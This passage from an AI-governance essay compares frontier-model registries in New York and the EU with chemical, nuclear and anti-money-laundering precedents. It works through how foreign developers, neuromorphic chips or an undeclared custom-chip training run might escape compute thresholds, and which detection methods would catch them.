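### Developers in other countries

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to apply the treaty's rules to everyone on its territory. The governments of all 193 member states have therefore promised to declare the chemical plants in their countries. New York's law covers only large frontier developers whose models have some connection with the state.

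Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts the weights online for free. A bank in Manhattan downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. The bank did not train the model, so it is probably not a frontier developer. The Shanghai company may have no staff, servers or customers in New York, and could argue that the bank brought the model into the state. Even if New York won that argument, it would struggle to collect $1,000 a day from a company with no assets in the state.

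This is a large gap compared with the chemical treaty, but the American precedents have it too. FSAP does not register plague laboratories in France, and the trial law does not cover a German trial with no connection to the United States. The trial law does influence foreign drug companies that want to sell to Americans, because they need FDA approval.

The EU AI Act also relies on market access for enforcement. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model with systemic risk there, even if the weights are free. The Commission then has someone to contact and can restrict the model if the provider does not comply. It has much less influence over a foreign developer that does not care about European customers.

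AI laws also leave out much of what governments do. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government laboratory with no sales would not meet New York's revenue test. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, was written mainly to control governments' weapons.

### Registration on different kinds of chip

Supporters of registries can argue that registration works whatever hardware a developer uses, because the duty applies to the model and need not specify a chip. This is mostly right as a description of the duty. Google trained its first Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, instead of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. Multiplying parameters by training tokens by six gives the same estimate of training compute for either kind of chip.

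California and New York count operations on integers (whole numbers) toward their thresholds, while the EU's threshold is stated only in floating-point operations, which use a format for decimals. A model trained mostly with integers could therefore fall outside the EU's presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, are a harder case. Many of their circuits work only when a signal arrives. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that their activity has no one-to-one equivalent in FLOP, so a powerful system could escape a compute threshold. It estimates that IBM's NorthPole chip needs roughly a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for similar accuracy. If the same reduction applied to training, a run that now takes 10^26 FLOP would count as 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

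It probably does not apply yet, because NorthPole is designed to run trained models, not train them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) criticises the industry's dependence on GPUs but does not claim that current neuromorphic chips outperform them on this kind of work. Ansari's survey does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. Legislators could prepare for such chips by adding a test based on what a model can do, as the EU has done with its power to designate models.

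The larger weakness is in finding developers that have not filed. Some of the best methods depend on which chips a developer uses and where it gets them.

### An undeclared run on custom chips

Suppose a trading firm with $2 billion in annual revenue designs its own AI chip and pays a manufacturer to make 40,000 of them. Each averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The firm puts the chips in its own building in upstate New York and trains a model for 90 days, using

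40,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The training run exceeds New York's threshold and the firm meets the revenue test, so the firm has to register. It does not register, and it uses the model only for trading.

| Means of detection | Would it find this run? |
|---|---|
| Records of GPU sales | No, because the firm bought none |
| Chip manufacturers' order books | Yes, if officials could see them |
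| Cloud companies' billing records | No, because the firm owns the chips |
| Electricity records | They would show a 56-megawatt building but not its purpose |
| Satellite images | They might show a likely data centre |
| Checks by customers or on public models | No, because nobody else uses the model |
| Company accounts | They would show a very large purchase |
| Staff and suppliers | Yes, if someone reported it |

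A registry that listed only known GPU models would miss custom chips. Manufacturers' records would be more useful than GPU sales records because custom chips need the same kind of factory as GPUs. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at advanced sizes (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. But no government routinely collects these plants' orders for this purpose.

The electricity company would notice a new 56-megawatt customer. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a large hospital campus, and 56 megawatts is not unusual for heavy industry. Officials would need the company's cooperation and a reason to pick out this building.

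If they did pick it out, more detailed power readings could help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that uses whole-facility readings and detected training in almost every five-minute window when the operator was not trying to hide it. The method tracks a rhythm in power use that probably comes from the repeated cycle of calculation and communication during training. The rhythm should therefore appear with other chips too, but someone would have to test that. The result is also weaker evidence of how well the method would work if the operator were trying to hide the training.

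People are the most promising source in this case. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers publicly listed for three models and found 287 for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The developers defined contributors differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But Google clearly still needed far more than a handful of people, even though it avoided Nvidia's chips. A firm that designs its own chips also has to involve chip engineers and the manufacturer.

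If 300 people knew about the run, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. If only 20 knew, it would be 18 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues share the same reasons to stay quiet, and many who knew about the chips would not know that the firm had to register. The number of people needed for a run may fall as AI systems take over more engineering work.

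A report would let the attorney general subpoena the training records. Checking them could be harder than usual, because an inspector who wanted to repeat part of the training on the same kind of custom chip would have to borrow the firm's. But some custom chips give more consistent results. Baker and colleagues note that Google's TPUs can produce exactly the same output each time, while GPUs often add numbers in a varying order, which causes small rounding differences.

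### Which analogy to use, if any

According to Ansari, Al Ramiah and colleagues favour the chemical analogy because the OPCW monitors the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. For AI, the equivalent ingredients would be chips. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development.

The comparison between chips and chemical ingredients is useful but imperfect. Thiodiglycol is gone once someone has turned it into mustard gas, whereas a chip can train many models for years. Officials therefore could not work out how many models a company had trained from the number of chips it had bought, and would also need to track how long the chips were in use.

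Wasil and colleagues also draw on the chemical treaty, but warn that inspections can expose trade secrets. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly for that reason. AI developers could raise the same objection about their models' weights, which an intruder could copy and use immediately.

Others prefer the nuclear analogy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. In one of them, Mauricio Baker (2023) argued that if governments focused on chips and prepared in advance, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be made no harder than those nuclear arms control has already handled. Girish Sastry and colleagues accepted the parallel between chips and uranium but noted that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no equivalent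 in nuclear technology. Hatz chose only works that draw on nuclear history, so the review cannot show whether the nuclear analogy is better than the chemical one.

Lennart Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari discusses, compare cloud companies to banks. A developer can split a training run among several providers, much as a money launderer splits a deposit to avoid a report. They suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose members set common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Copying it could spread AI registration to more countries without a treaty, but it would help little with the trading firm, which has no cloud provider to report it.

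Some writers doubt that any of these precedents fits AI well. Critics whom Hatz cites point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is mostly in private hands and changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas there was little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Michael Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. Milton Mueller, in Ansari's account, goes further, arguing that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. This is a serious objection to controlling every capable model, but a weaker one to registering the few companies that now run enormous data centres.

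Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, help people learn from past mistakes, and lead them to take ambitious proposals seriously. Learning from mistakes is the most convincing of these uses. The fact that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection is instructive whether or not a model resembles a nerve agent. Getting ambitious proposals taken seriously is a weaker benefit. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. This shows that governments will sometimes discuss a radical idea, but not that they will accept it or that it would work.

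Much of this disagreement concerns treaties between rival powers. New York and Illinois are attempting the smaller task of getting companies within their courts' jurisdiction to complete a form. FSAP and ClinicalTrials.gov are closer precedents for that task than the chemical or nuclear treaty.
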